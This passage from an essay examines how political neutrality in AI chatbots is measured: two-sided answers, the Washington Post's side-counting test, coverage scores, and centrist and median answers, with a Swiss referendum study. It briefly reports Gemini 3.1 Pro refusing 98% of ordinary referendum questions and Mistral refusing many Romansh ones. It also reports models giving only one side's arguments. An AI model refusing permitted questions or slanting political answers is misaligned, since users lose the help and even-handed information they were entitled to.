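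The rule counts people and ignores the quality of their arguments. That makes it hard for a developer to rig, but a good argument that few people have heard of would never qualify.

### Two answers to different questions

Suppose a user asks an AI system about the death penalty. The system writes one paragraph in favour, arguing that executions deter murder, and one against, arguing that the state has no right to kill. Both claims could be true, since something can deter murder and still be wrong. The user doesn't learn what supporters think about the state's right to kill or what opponents think about deterrence.

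A better answer would separate the question of whether executions deter murder from the question of whether the state may kill a murderer. People hold all four combinations of answers, including two that the usual pair of paragraphs omits. Someone might think that executions deter nobody but that murderers deserve them anyway. Someone else might accept the evidence for deterrence and still oppose executions on principle.

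Survey questions can have the same problem. To divide their participants into sides on gun control, Stray and colleagues asked whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. They considered asking only whether people favour stricter laws, but judged that the contrast between control and rights better captured the main disagreement. A person who wants background checks on every sale and a firm right to keep a handgun at home could reasonably say yes to both halves. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used the same question, and about 5% of their participants held a mixed view of this kind.

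The student debt question in Stray and colleagues' list is about cancelling $10,000 for each borrower, but the two positions listed for participants include no amount. Someone who would cancel $10,000 but not $100,000 would support the proposal in the question but might choose the position against cancellation.

Readers sometimes notice when an answer addresses the wrong question. Stray and colleagues collected written comments and sorted the complaints. People strongly disliked only 4% of the two-sided answers, and about 7% of those drew the complaint that the answer applied cost-benefit reasoning to a moral issue, so such cases were rare. But for someone who thinks deportation is a matter of basic rights, even a long paragraph on its economic drawbacks is a poor statement of their side.

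### Camps that do not hold their assigned positions

Writers often label the two cases "liberal" and "conservative", or attribute them to Democrats and Republicans. This works only if people's opinions line up along one axis, so that you can infer someone's position on unions from their position on taxes.

Stray and colleagues had 7,434 participants, each of whom stated a position on four of 20 issues. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which people's answers differ most, and then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining difference. The first direction matched the liberal-conservative axis, and the second accounted for almost as much variation. When the researchers drew each issue as an arrow on a map of these two directions, the arrows for labour unions and the death penalty ran nearly at right angles to the liberal-conservative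 axis. An answer that presents disapproval of unions as *the* conservative view therefore attributes to many conservatives an opinion they don't hold.

This evidence has some weaknesses. Each person answered only four of the 20 questions, leaving four-fifths of the table empty. The researchers acknowledge that the clumps of people on the map are an artefact of these gaps, which could also make the issues look less connected than they are. After the researchers coded every position as liberal or conservative, all the issues still correlated positively, including unions and the death penalty.

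A majority of participants also gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers. This would happen even if people were fairly loyal to their camps, so it isn't strong evidence against tidy camps. Someone who sides with their own camp four times out of five has only about a 41% chance of doing so on four issues in a row (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A party label probably predicts a group's average view fairly well and one member's view on a single issue poorly.

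Political camps also change their positions. Not long ago most leading Republicans defended free trade, but now a Republican president supports tariffs. A model trained mainly on older text could carefully describe the Republican case for free trade and attribute it to people who have since abandoned it.

The simplest remedy is to label the cases by policy. "The case for keeping the death penalty" is accurate no matter who believes it. Stray and colleagues similarly called the sides of each issue "for" and "against" and used the liberal and conservative labels only to add up results across issues. A user who asks what Republicans think about tariffs still needs an answer about Republicans, which requires recent polling.

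### Equal space

Developers can enforce equal length more easily than any other kind of equality. Stray and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write a one-sided answer for each side, then shorten both into paragraphs of the same length, between an opening and a closing that took no side. The whole answer could not exceed 150 words. The "for" paragraph came first for half the prompts on each issue and second for the other half. If the two paragraphs took up different numbers of lines on the screen, the researchers regenerated the answer.

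Two passages of the same length can still treat their subjects very differently. "A rise to $17 would increase pay for millions of workers" and "Critics worry that a rise to $17 might cost some jobs" each have 11 words, but the first asserts a benefit and the second only reports a worry. To avoid this, Stray and colleagues instructed the model to state each side's arguments as facts when it wrote the one-sided drafts.

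Giving two sides equal space can also put the side with the more complicated argument at a disadvantage. "The state should not kill" is complete in five words. The argument that a higher minimum wage would gradually lead employers to buy machines takes several sentences, and a strict word limit may reduce it to a slogan.

An answer can also favor one side through the strength of its arguments. A chatbot could give each side 60 words but choose a good argument for one and a weak argument for the other. Stray and colleagues hold that a fair answer should give the strongest arguments on each side, but they don't define "strongest" as most persuasive, because manipulation can be persuasive. They rely instead on the judgment of people on both sides, who can be expected to object to a weak version of their own case and to a misleading version of the other.

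Complaints from readers are not conclusive either. Psychologists have repeatedly found a "hostile media effect", in which people with strong opinions see even-handed coverage as biased against them. One of Stray and colleagues' participants wrote of the answer on school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin", and wanted the other side to have no space. On a question of values, that is asking for a partisan answer, but where the evidence strongly favors one side, it may be a fair objection to false balance.

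### A test that counted sides

In a June 2026 analysis, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the Washington Post counted an answer as balanced if it gave both sides. The Post asked six models political questions and sorted the replies by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. According to Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (June 24, 2026), ChatGPT mostly gave left-leaning arguments and Gemini mostly gave both sides.

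The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and xAI's Grok 4.3 in 40%. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, did so in 50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers.

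Some of the omissions were serious. The Decoder points out that most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, yet GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against it. A user who saw only the case against it would have missed the majority view.

Other questions penalised models for not making up an opposing side. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, saying that expansion could strengthen the American economy. On the Post's scale, this made its answer more balanced than a plain "no". But the test treated "yes" as the position of the American right, even though most Republicans don't want wars of conquest.

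The Post had also told the models to answer in no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade level, without using the first person or giving "the essay" a title. A later replication used the same instructions on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and got similar results. Its author then removed the word limit, then the rest of the instructions, and finally the fringe questions, keeping only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

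| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Without the instructions or the fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

For GPT-5.5, dropping the word limit accounts for 18 percentage points of the fall, dropping the other instructions for 28, and dropping the fringe questions for 18. The last figure shows how much of the original score came from questions where few people hold one of the two positions. Unlike the other two, it gives no new information about how the model answers any particular question.

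The word limit's effect is easy to understand, since 30 words barely hold one argument. The other instructions had an odder effect. When the author tested them one at a time, the ban on giving the essay a title seemed to matter more than the reading level, though the difference was within the margin of error. This is perhaps because the word "essay" suggests writing that argues for something. An instruction with no political content may therefore have changed how political the answers looked, and few chatbot users ask for an untitled 30-word essay.

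The replication used two AI judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to score more than 1,000 answers. Both judges come from companies whose models they were scoring, which could bias the scores. But GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced 178 of the Post's 180 original labels, and the author checked a sample of 30 scores by hand and agreed with all of them. The two judges agreed less on answers written without a word limit, where Fable 5 sometimes counted a right-leaning idea as presented even though the answer had given it little credence. People also have to use their judgment to decide how much of a hearing a view must get before it counts as a side.

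Under the most realistic conditions, GPT-5.5 gave both sides in 81.1% of its answers, but the AI judges found at least a slight leftward preference in 72.6% of the same answers. Even if every one-sided answer leaned left, at least 53.7% of all answers must have given both sides and still leaned left. For example, an answer on the death penalty might give supporters and opponents three sentences each and then remark that the evidence for abolition is stronger. Counting sides would not distinguish that answer from one that favours neither side. Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides in every answer under these conditions, and the judges still found a leftward preference in 29.5% of them.

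The original test therefore overstated how often the models leave out the right, and the replication's simple count understated how often they lean left. This means a developer can't show that a chatbot is neutral by counting the sides in its answers. A preference for one side isn't always a fault, though, because on some questions the evidence favours one side.

### Counting the views that an answer covers

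If two sides are too few, a chatbot could try to cover the whole range of reasonable views. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as acceptable at a given time. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish it from steerable pluralism, in which a model adopts whatever perspective the user requests, and from distributional pluralism, in which its answers match the proportions of opinion in a population. In the car-free streets example, a distributional model would favour broad expansion in half its replies, while an Overton-pluralist model would describe all three positions in every reply.

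Poole-Dayan and colleagues turned the idea into a score. For a model *M* and a question *x*, let *W*(*x*) be the set of distinct reasonable views on the question. Then

**Coverage(*M*, *x*) = (number of views in *W*(*x*) that the answer covers) ÷ (number of views in *W*(*x*))**

An answer covers a view if most people who hold that view feel the answer represents it. A model's overall score is its average coverage across all questions, so a perfect score is 1.

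The researchers found six distinct views on gun control. OpenAI's o4-mini represented two of them, so it scored 0.33. One was the view that laws should be stricter, which about 61% of participants held. The other was a mixed view that accepts regulation but affirms the right to own guns, which about 5% held. The researchers also use a weighted score, which adds up the shares of people whose views are represented, and on this o4-mini scored about 0.66. The other seven models in the study scored zero on gun control, which means that no group felt adequately represented by any of their answers.

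To measure coverage, the researchers recruited 1,208 people who matched the American population in age, sex, ethnicity and party. Each participant took three of 60 questions, 15 of which were political and 45 on subjects such as family, religion and work. For each question, participants wrote a short statement of their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other people. The researchers grouped participants by their votes and counted a group as covered if its average rating was at least 4.

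This test is stricter than the definition. If six of a group's ten members give an answer a 4 and the other four give it a 1, most of the group feels represented, but the average is 2.8, so the view counts as uncovered. The researchers tried lower thresholds, down to 3.6, and the same three models still led.

Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models' scores ranged from about 0.35 to 0.41. DeepSeek V3 came first, though most of the differences were too small to be reliable. Even if a user could combine the best parts of all eight models' answers, coverage would reach only 0.69. Scores on the political questions alone were lower, from 0.22 to 0.36, with o4-mini first and DeepSeek V3 last.

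The researchers later estimated the scores of newer models without new participants. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a person's written view and that person's ratings of other answers, and asked it to predict the missing rating. Its predictions ranked the original models much as people had. Its individual predictions were off by 0.66 of a point on average, hardly better than the 0.70 from using the person's average rating of the other answers. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest estimated coverage of 11 models on the political questions, at 0.19. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave both sides 93% of the time in the Post's test. The versions, instructions and methods all differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a model can reliably give two sides and still leave most people feeling unrepresented.

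### What the score depends on

Coverage can be measured without assuming that there are two positions, but only if someone can count the positions. Suppose people hold two views on a question and an answer covers one, for a score of 0.5. If a researcher then splits the covered view into two variants, and the holders of both feel represented, the same answer covers two views out of three and its score rises to 0.67. If the researcher had split the uncovered view instead, the score would have fallen to 0.33.

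The weighted version doesn't have this problem. If 60% of people hold the covered view, the answer scores 0.6 however many variants of that view the researcher finds, provided that all of those people still feel represented. But under the weighted version, a developer could easily raise a model's score by making it cater to majority opinion. Answers that satisfied only the largest group on each question would average 0.52, which is higher than seven of the eight models scored.

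Results from Poole-Dayan and colleagues show how far apart the two versions can be:

| Question | Distinct views | Model | Unweighted coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 6 | o4-mini | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Gay conversion therapy | 13 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| Death penalty | 9 | DeepSeek R1 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Diversity programmes | 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.25 | 0.02 |

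DeepSeek R1's answer on the death penalty looks fairly pluralistic because it covered four of the nine views, but only about 7% of the participants held one of those four.

The result on diversity programmes shows that a "view" can be held by a single person. The 1,208 participants each answered three of the 60 questions, so about 60 people answered each question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered one of the four views on diversity programmes, and 1.7% of those who answered held that view, which works out at one person. Satisfying that person was worth a quarter of the possible score. On firing government workers, the 19 views had about three holders each on average.

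A computer program sorted participants into groups using settings that people chose. It could start from a maximum of 10 or 20 groups and require each group to have at least one, three or five members. Together with two other settings, these options gave 54 combinations. For every question, the researchers ran each combination five times and kept the result that separated the groups most clearly. This procedure is sensible, and it found real differences, since participants approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. But 49% is a lot of agreement between people who supposedly hold distinct views. Some neighbouring groups could probably be merged without objection, and every merger would change the unweighted scores.

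Somebody must also decide which views are reasonable. The study borrows a definition that counts a view as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A view can pass one test and fail the other, as with a popular belief that the evidence refutes or a promising idea known only to a few economists. One participant in 60 is not a significant part of the population, so the view on diversity programmes with a single supporter would have to qualify on the evidence, and it is hard to say what evidence settles a question about values.

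"The population" also needs defining. The view that ordinary citizens should be free to carry handguns is mainstream in the United States and marginal in Britain, so the same answer would have different coverage in the two countries. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed work available up to October 14, 2026 and found only four studies that measured Overton pluralism against a defined group of people. All four used a whole population, and none compared countries or checked whether a model covered the range of views within a minority. A score from an American sample is evidence about Americans and will go out of date as their opinions change.

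One way to avoid sorting people into groups is to count claims. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, break people's written responses to a question into separate claims that don't overlap, and check how many of them appear in a model's answer. Their method also covers discussions that people had naturally, outside any survey. However, deciding how to divide responses into claims raises the same difficulty as deciding how to divide people into groups. "A higher minimum wage reduces employment" could be one claim or separate claims about teenagers, restaurants and small towns.

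Mundada and colleagues found that models cover fewer of the other views when a user reveals what they believe. A developer who tests a chatbot only with impartial questions will therefore overestimate the range of views seen by users who share their opinions with it.

Stray and colleagues raise a different objection, that a coverage score always improves as an answer includes more perspectives, although adding one group's view may annoy another group and long answers are harder to read. This applies less to the experiment than to the formula, because participants rated whole answers, and a group that found its view only near the end of a long answer could have given it a low rating. But a score based on whether people feel represented does not penalise an answer for being too long to finish if everyone considers it complete.

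### Coverage and perceived neutrality

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models covering more views tended to seem more slanted. They compared their coverage scores with an earlier study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, in which Americans judged whether models' answers favoured Democrats or Republicans. The correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41.

The comparison covers only seven models and 15 questions. If coverage and perceived neutrality were unrelated, a sample of seven models would still show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, more than a third of the time. The result is some evidence that seeming neutral does not guarantee wide coverage, but it is too weak to show that developers must trade one for the other.

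The researchers suggest that a model may seem neutral because it gives a single centrist or generic answer that leaves out minority views, while a model that presents several views may strike readers as biased. The first claim is plausible, but the second fits their leading example, o4-mini, less well. This model had the widest coverage on the political questions and was one of the most slanted in the earlier study. Yet on climate policy it covered only one of four views, the one in favour of regulation, which about 80% of participants held. On gun control it covered the 61% who wanted stricter laws and a small mixed group. At least on these questions, o4-mini seems to have scored well because its answers matched the views of many people, and readers who disagreed with those views had good reason to call the answers slanted.

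## Answers from the political centre

Answers that cover every view are long, and limiting them to two views leaves people out. A developer might therefore prefer a single answer from somewhere in the middle, such as the $12 compromise on the minimum wage. Such an answer is short and definite, and neither party can accuse the chatbot of repeating the other's programme.

The political centre has both supporters and opponents. In the blog post *Political Bias in AI* (2025), a self-described moderate objects to centrists who call themselves neutral: "Centrism is an ideology, just as much as conservatism and liberalism are." Centrists tend to believe that change should be gradual, that opponents should compromise, and that courts, legislatures and other existing institutions mostly deserve trust. Many people reject these beliefs. For example, someone who considers a minimum wage of $7.25 an hour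 exploitation wants it raised without delay, and someone who thinks any minimum wage violates freedom of contract wants it abolished, not just lowered.

Some of the best-known attacks on moderation come from opposite ends of American politics. *Can You Reason with a Radical?*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, cites the claim by Barry Goldwater, the 1964 Republican presidential candidate, that moderation in the pursuit of justice is no virtue. In 1963, Martin Luther King wrote from a jail in Birmingham, Alabama, that he was gravely disappointed with white moderates who told Black Americans to wait.

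A commenter on the blog post replied that centrism covers many ideologies, some of them contradictory. One centrist takes a middle position on everything, while another strongly favours both war and immigration and looks moderate only when someone averages the two positions. This correction is fair, so a developer who asks for "the centrist answer" has not specified which one. People use "the centre" for the midpoint between the main camps, for the median opinion in a population, and for a tradition of thought that values moderation.

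### Splitting the difference

The midpoint is the easiest of these to calculate. If one side wants a minimum wage of $7 and the other wants $15, the midpoint is $11. If the second side asks for $25 instead, the midpoint becomes $16, a dollar more than that side originally wanted, although nothing has changed for workers or employers. The first side could respond by demanding no minimum wage, which would bring the midpoint down to $12.50. A chatbot that always recommended the midpoint would reward whichever side exaggerated more.

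The midpoint also depends on which camps someone chooses to compare. The midpoint between a $15 minimum wage and a $7 one is $11, but the midpoint between $15 and no minimum wage is $7.50, and both pairs reflect real disagreements.

The argument to moderation, or fallacy of the middle ground, is the mistake of believing a claim because it lies between two others. If one map puts a village north of a river and another puts it south, that is not evidence that the village is in the river. But the middle can be a good guess. When several people estimate the weight of a pumpkin, the average is often closer than most of the individual estimates, because the overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. This works if people guess honestly and make different mistakes. Political demands are partly bargaining positions, and members of a camp copy each other, so the midpoint between camps has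 no such advantage. A developer who recommends $11 needs the same kind of evidence as one who recommends $7 or $15.

### The median opinion

The median is harder to manipulate than the average. Suppose five people want minimum wages of $7, $8, $11, $15 and $17. The median is $11, because two people want less and two want more. If the last person demands $25 instead of $17, the median stays at $11, while the average rises from $11.60 to $13.20.

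The median voter theorem, which the economist Duncan Black derived in 1948, also provides a democratic argument for the median. If opinions lie along one line and everybody prefers options closer to their own, the median beats any other option in a majority vote. Here, $11 would beat $12 because the three people who want $11 or less would all vote for it, and it would beat $10 because the three who want $11 or more would vote for it.

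This makes the median a reasonable choice for a group that has to pick one number. It is still a political position, and four of the five people in the example do not hold it. *Political Bias in AI* quotes the blogger Philosophy Bear, who asks whether an unbiased system would have the views of the median American or the median living human, and points out that both are just political positions.

The theorem can also fail once a dispute involves two issues. Suppose three people are discussing how to help low-paid workers. They can raise the minimum wage by *x* dollars an hour and add a government subsidy of *y* dollars an hour. Ana wants neither, so her ideal policy is (0, 0). Ben wants a $4 rise and no subsidy, or (4, 0). Cleo wants a $4 subsidy and no rise, or (0, 4). Each person prefers policies closer to their own ideal, measured in a straight line.

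When asked about each issue separately, two of the three want no rise and two want no subsidy. The median on each issue is zero, so the centre is (0, 0), which means doing nothing.

A second interviewer asks how much more low-paid workers should receive in total (*x* + *y*). Ana answers 0, and Ben and Cleo both answer 4, so the median is 4. The interviewer then asks how much more employers should pay than taxpayers (*x* − *y*). The answers are 0, 4 and −4, so the median is 0. Together, the two medians give (2, 2), a $2 rise and a $2 subsidy. Although nobody has changed their mind and both interviewers have calculated the medians correctly, the first would report that the centre opposes any help for low-paid workers, and the second that it favours an extra $4 an hour.

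A vote does not settle which of them is right. The table gives the square of each person's distance from each of four policies, so a lower number means the person likes that policy better.

| Policy (rise, subsidy) | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Loses to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 16 | 16 | (2, 2), with the votes of Ben and Cleo |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 8 | 8 | (2, 0), with the votes of Ana and Ben |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 4 | 20 | (0, 1), with the votes of Ana and Cleo |
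| (0, 1) | 1 | 17 | 9 | (0, 0), with the votes of Ana and Ben |

After four votes, the group is back where it started. Whoever decides when to stop voting decides the policy.

Usually, no policy can survive every majority vote. In 1967 Charles Plott worked out the conditions under which one can, and McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, describe those conditions as extremely restrictive. Roughly, the voters on one side of the policy must exactly balance the voters on the opposite side, in every direction. If Cleo wanted to cut the minimum wage by $4 and have no subsidy, Ana would be exactly between Ben and Cleo, and (0, 0) would win every vote. If Cleo instead wanted the same cut and a ten-cent subsidy, the voters would no longer balance, and some other policy would beat (0, 0).

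Without that balance, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other, as McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*. But Feld, Grofman and Miller showed in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is much easier to move a group towards the centre than away from it. In practice, a plausible series of votes will therefore probably end in the central area, and Ana, Ben and Cleo are unlikely to end up with a $20 subsidy.

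There can therefore be a central area without a central point, but a chatbot that recommends a policy has to pick a point. It could use the average of the three ideals. That average is about $1.33 of each kind of help, whichever pair of questions an interviewer asks. However, Ana and Ben would both prefer a $1.20 rise with no subsidy. Cleo could also raise the average subsidy to $3.33 by asking for $10, so averaging again rewards exaggeration.

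### A centre that moves

Even where a centre is easy to identify, it depends on the place and the year. An American survey in 2010 asked whether to abolish the minimum wage and whether to raise it to $15. Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, counted opposing both as the moderate position, which keeps a national minimum wage in place. Switzerland has no national minimum wage. In 2014 about 76% of Swiss voters rejected one of roughly 4,000 francs a month, and a questionnaire for the 2023 election asked whether the country should introduce one of 4,000 francs. A chatbot that treated a national minimum wage as moderate would be repeating ordinary opinion in the United States but supporting a heavily defeated reform in Switzerland.

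The political centre can move a long way within one country, as it has on same-sex marriage in the United States. In 1996, majorities of both parties in Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act, which defined marriage for federal purposes as the union of a man and a woman. In surveys from 2016 to 2018, Fowler and colleagues found that 78% of moderates gave the liberal answer on same-sex marriage. A language model's training text covers both periods and many countries, so the middle of that text may not match the middle of opinion anywhere today.

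### Using the centre as zero

Researchers who measure political bias need a zero point, and they often use the political centre. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) combined four measures to rank models from least to most biased. For one measure, a language model labelled policy recommendations for the United States as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. A model that recommended a compromise on every question would look unbiased on that measure, even though it would be taking a position each time.

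A score near zero can also mean that a model has no coherent views. Rozado tested base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. They scored close to the centre on three political questionnaires but leaned slightly left on the other three measures. Rozado suggests that the questionnaires may have been misleading because base models often answer incoherently. Random answers to a balanced questionnaire tend to cancel out, producing a score near the centre.

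Ratings can differ on where the political centre lies. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models to rate the slant of about 1,000 news articles published between October and December 2025. The articles came from Ground News, a service that rates news outlets from far left to far right. The models saw each article's headline and opening paragraph and scored it from −3 for far left to +3 for far right. On average, the scores were 0.26 to the left of the Ground News ratings, and 24 of the 26 models differed in that direction. The researchers concluded that models tend to label neutral articles as left-leaning.

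Their numbers support a weaker conclusion. The 0.26 figure is an average over all the articles, including those from left-wing and right-wing outlets. The right-wing outlets in the sample had more extreme ratings than the left-wing ones, so a model that gave every article a zero would also have erred to the left, by about 0.09. The models chose the centre label for articles from centre outlets 48% of the time, but the researchers do not report how many of the misses were to the left. Ground News also rates whole outlets rather than individual articles, so a weather report from a left-leaning newspaper counts as left-leaning.

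The researchers also found that models recognised far-left articles 19.2% of the time and far-right articles 2.1% of the time. The far-left figure comes from 78 judgments, the number 26 models would make if each judged just three articles.

If the shift is real, the models seem to place the centre slightly to the right of where the raters place it, since a reader who thinks that neutral news leans left is measuring from further right. This is surprising because when Sakhawat and colleagues gave the same models the Political Compass, a questionnaire with separate economic and social scales, all 26 landed on the economic left. A model's economic views also did not predict its errors on economic news. Someone who thinks that American media raters put the centre too far to the left could see the shift as a correction.

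### Models that vote with the centre

Other research places models near the centre on some tests. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) used two tests to compare models with the six main Swiss parties. The first was Smartvote, an online questionnaire that candidates fill in so that voters can find those who share their views. Barmettler gave its questions to 72 models, kept the 66 that answered enough of them, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament.

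For the second test, nine leading models had to vote yes or no on 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. In the main version, they received only the summary from the booklet that the government sends to voters. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of these questions, which left eight models.

On the questionnaire, the models mostly agreed more with the left than with the right. On the referendums, most of them agreed most with Die Mitte, whose name means "the centre", and with the FDP. The models were 4 percentage points closer to the Social Democrats than to Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points closer to Die Mitte than to the Social Democrats on the referendums. The result is limited because it covers only eight models, but the rightward shift was consistent enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The word "centrist" fits these answers only loosely,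 since the FDP is the second most right-wing of the six parties on the study's own scale.

Some of this apparent centrism may be a tendency to reject change. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 40, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Parties on the left recommend change more often, so a model that rejects nearly everything will disagree with them more often, even if it has no centrist views and simply defaults to the status quo. This doesn't explain the other six models, which voted yes on 45% to 65% of the proposals.

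Memory could be another cause. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side in 47 of the 48 referendums, including 12 of the 13 closest, and its training text probably included news reports of many of the results. Barmettler argues that remembering the results would not determine which party a model agrees with. But it would lead models to agree with Die Mitte if that party was usually on the winning side, as parties in the middle often are. Barmettler also found no significant drop in how often models matched the outcome of votes held after their release, but the two models with published figures had only eight such votes each, too few to rule out a modest effect.

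Some models' answers also depended on the language of the question. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the proposals, but Mistral did so on only half. Mistral voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and on 82% in Romansh, though it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. A developer who tested Mistral only in German would have missed this difference.

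Barmettler compares the models to cautious civil servants, but also calls them an "invisible coalition partner", meaning an unelected participant in the country's political bargaining. The second description fits the question of neutrality better, because in Switzerland the centre has its own party, Die Mitte, which competes with the others. If a Social Democrat and a Die Mitte supporter asked one of these models how to vote, the Die Mitte supporter would get their own party's recommendation more often, and the Social Democrat would have good reason to complain of bias.

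### The defence of moderation

Defenders of moderation can reply that it was never meant to be a fixed position between parties. Aurelian Craiutu, a political theorist at Indiana University, makes this case in *Why Not Moderation?*, a book of letters to young radicals. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Craiutu on the Courage and Nonconformism of Moderation* (2023), he does not equate moderation with centrism and says there are moderates on both sides of the political spectrum. He thinks they need courage because moderation is risky. According to the blog, people who share an opinion often compete to prove their loyalty to it, and anyone who resists this pressure may suffer for it.

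The Los Angeles Review of Books describes Craiutu's moderation as an ethos that includes modesty, and Il Foglio's *The subversive power of moderation* (2026) connects it to the scepticism of Michael Oakeshott, a British philosopher who distrusted attempts to rebuild politics from abstract principles. This is mainly advice about how to hold an opinion. A chatbot could follow it by stating how uncertain a recommendation is, taking objections seriously and changing its answer when a user gives a good reason. It could do all this while recommending a minimum wage of $17 or $7.25, and it could also recommend $12 arrogantly.

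Craiutu does not entirely separate manner from position. The book's chapter *Centrism* (2023) presents centrism as another face of moderation and discusses topics on which a centrist agenda would be desirable. In *Roundtable*, a review of the book, Lok (2024) adds that moderates and radicals define each other. If so, a chatbot that calls $12 the moderate figure also implies that the other figures are radical, and people who want them may disagree.

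Good arguments support taking the middle position as well as the modest tone. One is that people who are uncertain should avoid large mistakes. Suppose that, based on the research, the best minimum wage is equally likely to be $8 or $16, and that the harm of a wrong figure grows with the square of the error. Choosing $12 guarantees an error of $4, for a harm of 16. Choosing either $8 or $16 gives an even chance of no harm or a harm of 64, which averages 32, so $12 is the cautious choice.

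The conclusion depends on how harm grows with the error. If harm is proportional to the error, then $8, $12 and $16 do equally well on average. If a policy works only when it is complete, the middle may be the worst choice, since half a bridge costs a lot of money and can't be crossed. The argument also starts from two estimates based on research, so it doesn't support a figure halfway between two parties' demands.

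One argument for gradual change is that a small rise in the minimum wage is easier to reverse than a large one and lets researchers see what happens to jobs. People on either side could accept this argument, but they would weigh it differently. A worker on $7.25 an hour loses income from the delay if the larger rise would have been harmless, while a worker who would have lost a job benefits from it. A chatbot that recommends going slowly has made a judgment about these possible harms, which may well be correct.

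Compromise can also be fair. People who disagree about wages have to live under one law, and when each side gives something up, neither has simply imposed its will. But much of that fairness comes from the bargaining. Legislators who accept a smaller rise in return for a larger subsidy have agreed to the exchange, and they know which concessions matter most to their voters. A chatbot that proposes $12 has consulted nobody. It also doesn't need to find a compromise, because its users can go on disagreeing after reading its answer.

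### How many people hold centrist views

Another defence of centrist answers is that they match what many people think, though political scientists disagree about how many. A survey that records only support or opposition can make several kinds of people look moderate, because anyone who gives a mix of liberal and conservative answers ends up near the middle.

Fowler and colleagues used a statistical model to try to separate three patterns in 285,485 responses to American surveys from 2010 to 2018. They estimated that 72.8% of respondents gave answers that fit a single line from liberal to conservative. A genuine moderate on that line might oppose both raising the minimum wage to $20 and cutting it to $5. An estimated 20.7% had real opinions that did not fit the line, such as wanting both higher taxes for Social Security and the repeal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for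 older people. The remaining 6.5% answered as though they were guessing.

Many of the people in the first group were near the middle of the line. In U.S. House elections, their votes were four to five times as responsive to the candidates' ideologies as the votes of liberals and conservatives. This evidence suggests that real moderates are numerous and that politicians have good reason to listen to them.

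In their reply, *"Moderates"*, Broockman and Lauderdale (2025) object that the method finds too many people who fit the line. It can place those people anywhere along the line, but it treats people with unusual opinions as if they all held roughly the same ones. If libertarians fill that category, the method has to place someone with the opposite mixture of views on the line, often near its middle. Broockman and Lauderdale tested this by simulating 5,000 people whose views on 15 subjects were unrelated to each other, alongside two equally large groups with more ideological views. The method placed about three-quarters of the people with unrelated views on the line, and it was especially likely to count them as moderates.

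The objection seems right about the method, but it doesn't show how many real moderates there are. Broockman and Lauderdale cite an earlier study by Broockman that measured this more directly and found that, on a typical issue, only 18% of voters supported a policy more moderate than those of the two parties. A Boston Review contributor who wants parties to move toward the centre accepts Broockman's finding that most moderates mix left-wing and right-wing views.

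More recent evidence supports this. Strength In Numbers (2026) reports that Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked thousands of Americans to describe their ideal party and used a language model to group the replies. Most self-described moderates fell into groups that were left-wing, right-wing, hostile to the political system or mainly concerned with affordability.

A developer who wants to please moderates should be careful about giving them centrist answers. A person who wants a $17 minimum wage and much stricter immigration rules may call herself a moderate, and a chatbot that proposes a $12 minimum wage and a small change to immigration law will disappoint her on both issues. Poole-Dayan and colleagues similarly suggested that a centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out minority views.

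If Fowler and colleagues are closer to the truth, centrists are a sizeable group and more people will welcome a centrist answer. That answer still isn't neutral, because a chatbot that adopts centrists' opinions favours them just as one with liberal opinions favours liberals. The size of the group may be a good reason for a politician to move towards it, but a politician, unlike a neutral chatbot, is supposed to take positions.

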